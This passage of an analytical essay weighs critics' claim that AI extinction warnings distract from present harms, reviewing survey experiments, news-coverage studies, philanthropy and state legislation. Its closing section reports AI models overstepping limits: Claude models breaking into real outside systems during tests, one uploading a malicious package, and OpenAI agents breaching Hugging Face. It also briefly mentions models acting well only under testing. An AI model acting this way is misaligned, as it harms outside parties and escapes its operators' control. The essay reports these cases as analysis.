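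None of this shows whether AI could cause human extinction. A danger may be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Richards's coauthors, is a vice president at Google, which could gain from calming the public just as a rival could gain from frightening it. It would be silly to dismiss their argument about checkpoints for that reason. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a company's word for what its unreleased models can do, or when the company is proposing the rules. Even if the industry leaders turned out to be right about extinction, Lazar and colleagues could still object that the rules those leaders wanted would entrench them.

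### The signatories' reply

In August 2023, Brauner and Chan responded to the suspicion of an industry ploy by pointing out that most signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. This rebuts the crudest charge, but it doesn't answer Calo, who had already granted that most signatories were sincere, or Lazar and colleagues, whose complaint was about the executives. It would not satisfy Hanna and Bender either, since they say industry also pays for a disproportionate amount of academic AI research.

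They answered the distraction claim by arguing that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. They gave the example of an algorithm that was supposed to allocate health care by need but used past spending as a stand-in. The algorithm discriminated against Black patients because institutions had spent less on them. Another cause is competition without enough accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

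The Dutch case closely resembles MiDAS, the Michigan fraud-detection system that Parthasarathy uses as her main example, and weak accountability explains both. Unreliable design describes MiDAS poorly, because the system followed its rules as written. Research on making AI behave as intended would therefore have done little for the people it flagged for fraud. The health algorithm is also a weaker parallel than it looks. Its designers chose a bad measure, which other people could discover and replace, whereas the signatories fear a system that would resist correction.

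Calo has since given a better example, though he was discussing legal blame. He imagines a hybrid car that experiments with its own settings to save energy and learns that it is most efficient when it starts the day with a full battery. One night the owner forgets to plug it in, so the car runs its engine in the closed garage to recharge, and the fumes kill the family. Its makers gave it a harmless goal and never imagined what it would do to reach it. Many signatories fear the same kind of failure on a larger scale.

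Brauner and Chan compared AI to climate change, where governments have to deal with air pollution and current disasters while also trying to prevent worse weather later. They admitted that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Their reply therefore answers Calo's argument about finite attention, and the similar one by Richards and colleagues, wherever one measure would help with both problems. It doesn't help a funder choose between two different projects for a single grant.

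### What to do instead

The critics' main positions, with blanks where they have taken none on extinction, are as follows.

| | Is extinction plausible? | Does discussing it do harm? | Why do people warn of it? | What should happen instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna | No | Yes, it misdirects regulators | Companies want to look powerful | Policy based on research into actual harms |
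| Calo | The risk is low | Yes, attention is finite | It is cheap and good marketing, though most signatories are sincere | Technology assessment and protection for whistleblowers |
| Lazar and colleagues, 2023 | Perhaps, but not soon | It may worsen likelier risks | Industry leaders stand to gain power | Institutions that reduce present risks and prepare for new ones |
| Richards and colleagues | Very unlikely | Yes, if it becomes a global priority | Sincere concern | Work on present harms, with some research on extreme risks |
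| AI Now Institute | | | | Worker organizing and firm limits on the most harmful uses |
| Parthasarathy | | | | Affected communities help design and regulate technology |

Ryan Calo's position is the closest to Parthasarathy's. Both draw on science and technology studies, cite One Laptop per Child as a warning, and deny that society must accept whatever companies put on sale. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025), he regrets the loss of the Office of Technology Assessment, whose nonpartisan experts advised Congress from the 1970s to the 1990s. Parthasarathy also wants technologies to be assessed, but with a larger role for the people who live with them.

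Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made a similar point six months before Parthasarathy's asteroid remark, writing that AI's future is "fundamentally within our collective control". They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted godlike AI. Lazar and Pascal later asked whether democracies should even allow companies to pursue AGI. AI Now looks to organized workers for the power to change the industry's direction, while Parthasarathy usually starts with a single community. Her proposals don't depend on extinction being unlikely, so a signatory could support all of them without changing their mind about the risk.

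Kapoor and Narayanan's program would be harder for a signatory to accept. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they argued against relying on restrictions to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, because AI has no bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and rivals can match the best models within months. They would rather strengthen the defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully. They admit that attackers had the advantage for a time when the internet was new, and could again. Their plan mainly addresses people who misuse AI, though, and better defenses against criminals may not be enough against a system that nobody controls.

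Even so, they say both camps support transparency, auditing, and legal protection for people doing safety research. They had not yet seen concrete federal action on any of the three. Brauner and Chan also asked for independent audits before and after release, human oversight of critical decisions, and more public money for research outside industry. Richards and colleagues expected everyone to agree on keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Calo argues for protecting outside researchers partly by citing Volkswagen, whose cars such researchers caught running more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. The same protection would help someone who suspected an AI model of behaving well only during testing.

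Parthasarathy would have auditors study how people use a system, while Brauner and Chan also want them to check whether it could escape human control or copy itself. One agency could do both, but the two camps would probably disagree about restricting models that anyone can download. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose such restrictions, and Richards and colleagues fear they would have bad side effects.

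Bender and Hanna are unlikely to join any such alliance. Their podcast guest Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, rejected the idea that progressives should side with those who fear extinction as an "enemy of my enemy" fallacy, and Bender said that neither the doomsayers nor the technology right represents most people's interests. But they too want regulators to rely on research that companies don't control. A law that opened AI models to outside testing would make more of that research possible, even if half the legislators voted for it because they feared extinction.

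## Evidence on whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Critics who say that extinction warnings distract from present harms tend to treat several possible effects as one. The warnings might make the public worry less about biased software and lost jobs. They might draw news coverage and donations away from people who work on those problems. Or they might let AI companies and technical experts decide what legislators spend their time on. Any of these could happen without the others, and the evidence about public worry is by far the best.

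### Public worry

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would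 matter if it happened. Not every experiment included all three ratings.

The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines. The number in brackets is the adjusted P value, the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
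|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
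| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady, and it rose in February. The exception was in May, when the impact rating fell by about a twentieth of the scale, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this fall. The reported figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the June estimate, so a fall as big as May's is unlikely among Americans. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June ones were, so the headlines could still have had that effect in Britain.

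Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more careful than their title. Hoes said only that talk of distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The LessWrong essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in calling the finding "rather definitive" and treating it as clear proof that doom headlines increase concern about immediate harms, which only the February experiment supports.

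Participants in the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the existential scenarios literally. Perhaps they didn't, or perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to reflect the difference between a biased algorithm and human extinction.

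Reading five headlines in a survey is also a poor substitute for following months of news. On a front page, one story takes the place of another, but nobody in the experiments missed a story about discrimination because they were reading about extinction. The participants were also not the editors, foundation officers or legislators who decide what gets covered, funded and regulated. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, raises a similar reservation. It discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

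Some people who want the public to take AI risk seriously complain instead that extinction warnings don't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of campaigning and policy organizations, argue that the warnings have failed to produce lasting mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings don't engage most people enough to displace much concern about present harms.

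### News coverage

Extinction is a small part of news coverage of AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to sort the harms described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% of the articles covered existential risks, compared with about 51% for societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 33% for legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, and under 2% for environmental harm. The model's accuracy was mediocre, and the researchers kept only the six categories in which it caught at least 70% of the cases that human coders had identified. Still, errors of that size are unlikely to account for the gap between 7% and 51%.

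A related six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), classified 37% of American articles under socioeconomic and environmental harms and 20% under the safety failures and limitations of AI systems. Not all of that 20% concerned existential risk, since left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about loss of control and the end of humanity.

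Both studies average over almost three years, so they would not show whether extinction warnings pushed discrimination out of the news for six weeks in the spring of 2023.

A critic could also accept that coverage of present harms grew and still argue that extinction warnings reduced its share of AI news. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. With that much growth, discrimination could have dropped from half of all AI coverage to a quarter and still had five times as many articles as before. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects press reports of harm, shows a similar pattern, in which incidents get more coverage than they used to but make up a smaller share of AI news. However, *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference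 talk about the same monitor, describes the share as stable. Even a falling share would not show that extinction warnings were responsible, since AI news also covers product launches and investment.

Present harms also compete with one another for coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, whose shares of coverage have shifted over time. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) lists synthetic media, child safety, fraud and disruption to jobs among the themes that have gained. Time reported that self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often cited in incidents before 2023, and that incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered those involving all three combined. The kind of harm Parthasarathy writes about, such as the MiDAS accusations,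 may have lost more attention to deepfakes than to extinction warnings.

More recently, AI has received a lot of news coverage. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon found that AI appeared in about 10% of stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American dailies emphasized everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures.

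### Searches, followers and money

People who campaign against present harms kept public attention when the warnings came out. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and the AI Now Institute were higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings, though searches for autonomous weapons fell. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the warnings than before.

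General interest in AI was also rising, so a fairer comparison holds it constant. With that adjustment, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and with fewer for copyright. Most of the other people, groups and topics showed no clear relationship. This comparison is sound only if nothing besides general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe. Journalists sought out Bender partly because she disputed the warnings, and a reader who looks her up after an argument about extinction may not learn anything about biased software.

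Grants also grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, Hanna's employer, rose by about two-thirds over the same period. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided to give some of this money before the warnings.

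Much larger sums followed in October 2025, when ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, started Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes it as an attempt to loosen the developers' grip on the technology. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, its president, John Palfrey, sounded much like Parthasarathy when he complained that "it can often feel like this technology is happening to us".

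AI safety has even more money. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists funders who together gave more than $500 million in 2025, about $400 million of it from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its forecast for the 2026 total is about $1.8 billion. These are rough estimates with some double counting, and they include funding for work on cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as on extinction. Even so, they are much larger than Humanity AI's $100 million a year.

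That gap supports a complaint about imbalance, but the distraction claim needs more evidence. Several of these funders were active years before 2023, and nobody has shown that their donors would otherwise have paid for civil rights work. The gap may well widen. According to The Next Web, Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. The Next Web also points out that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of the companies being examined.

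None of these trends can establish cause, because nobody knows what would have happened without the warnings. The Algorithmic Justice League's grants went up, but they might have gone up further. ChatGPT raised interest in all AI topics at almost the same time, and no country got the chatbot without the warnings to serve as a comparison. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same point in the signatories' favor. Some critics blame extinction talk for the hype and investment around AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the alarm. A better test would compare later coverage of discrimination in newspapers that led with the extinction statement and in similar ones that ignored it.

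### The legislative agenda

Policymakers continued to address present harms after the warnings. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress also introduced bills in 2023 on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said they did not mean to belittle present harms, which they thought existing international and national processes could handle better. That division of labor is reasonable if those processes work, but Parthasarathy's cases are largely about the failure of such processes.

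Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that international AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. It argues that the change was right because resources are limited. Its case for waiting relied on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, which is much less plausible now than when it was published. But the shift in Paris shows that extinction warnings did not permanently dominate the agenda.

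American states have since acted on both kinds of danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

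The lawsuits make it hard to argue that extinction warnings have displaced all attention to present harms, but they may have displaced some of it. Without the warnings, legislators might have spent the same months on discrimination, or they might have passed no AI laws at all. The new laws make companies prepare for disasters, while the attorneys general are suing over injuries that they say ChatGPT has already caused. That contrast is awkward for anyone who shares Parthasarathy's doubts about litigation. But it doesn't hold for every present harm, since New York has also banned facial recognition in schools.

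Narayanan, who endorsed the distraction claim in 2023, has withdrawn it. In a comment reproduced in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he wrote that he "was wrong about the distraction argument" and that he had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published. On policy, he said that since Biden's order, people concerned with AI safety and those concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. The essay suggests that disputes over AI ethics have instead harmed work on AI safety by making Trump's officials hostile to the word "safety". It offers little evidence for this, but Hoes and Gilardi's findings don't contradict it.

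The suspicion about companies is harder to dismiss. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms. But it questions whether those executives owe their prominence to extinction talk, and notes that companies also publicly express concern about immediate harms that could hurt their brands. Settling the matter would require tracing particular bills to find out who proposed or removed provisions and what reasons they gave.

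Some recent incidents are hard to classify as either present harm or loss of control. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but through ordinary human error the tests were misconfigured and connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, so this was far from the rogue system that many signatories fear, but the models still went beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI's agents breached the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company brought in outside investigators,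 including Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving helped to start Redwood and still funds it, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. A donor known for its concern about future AI had therefore helped to pay for expertise that was useful after an actual break-in.
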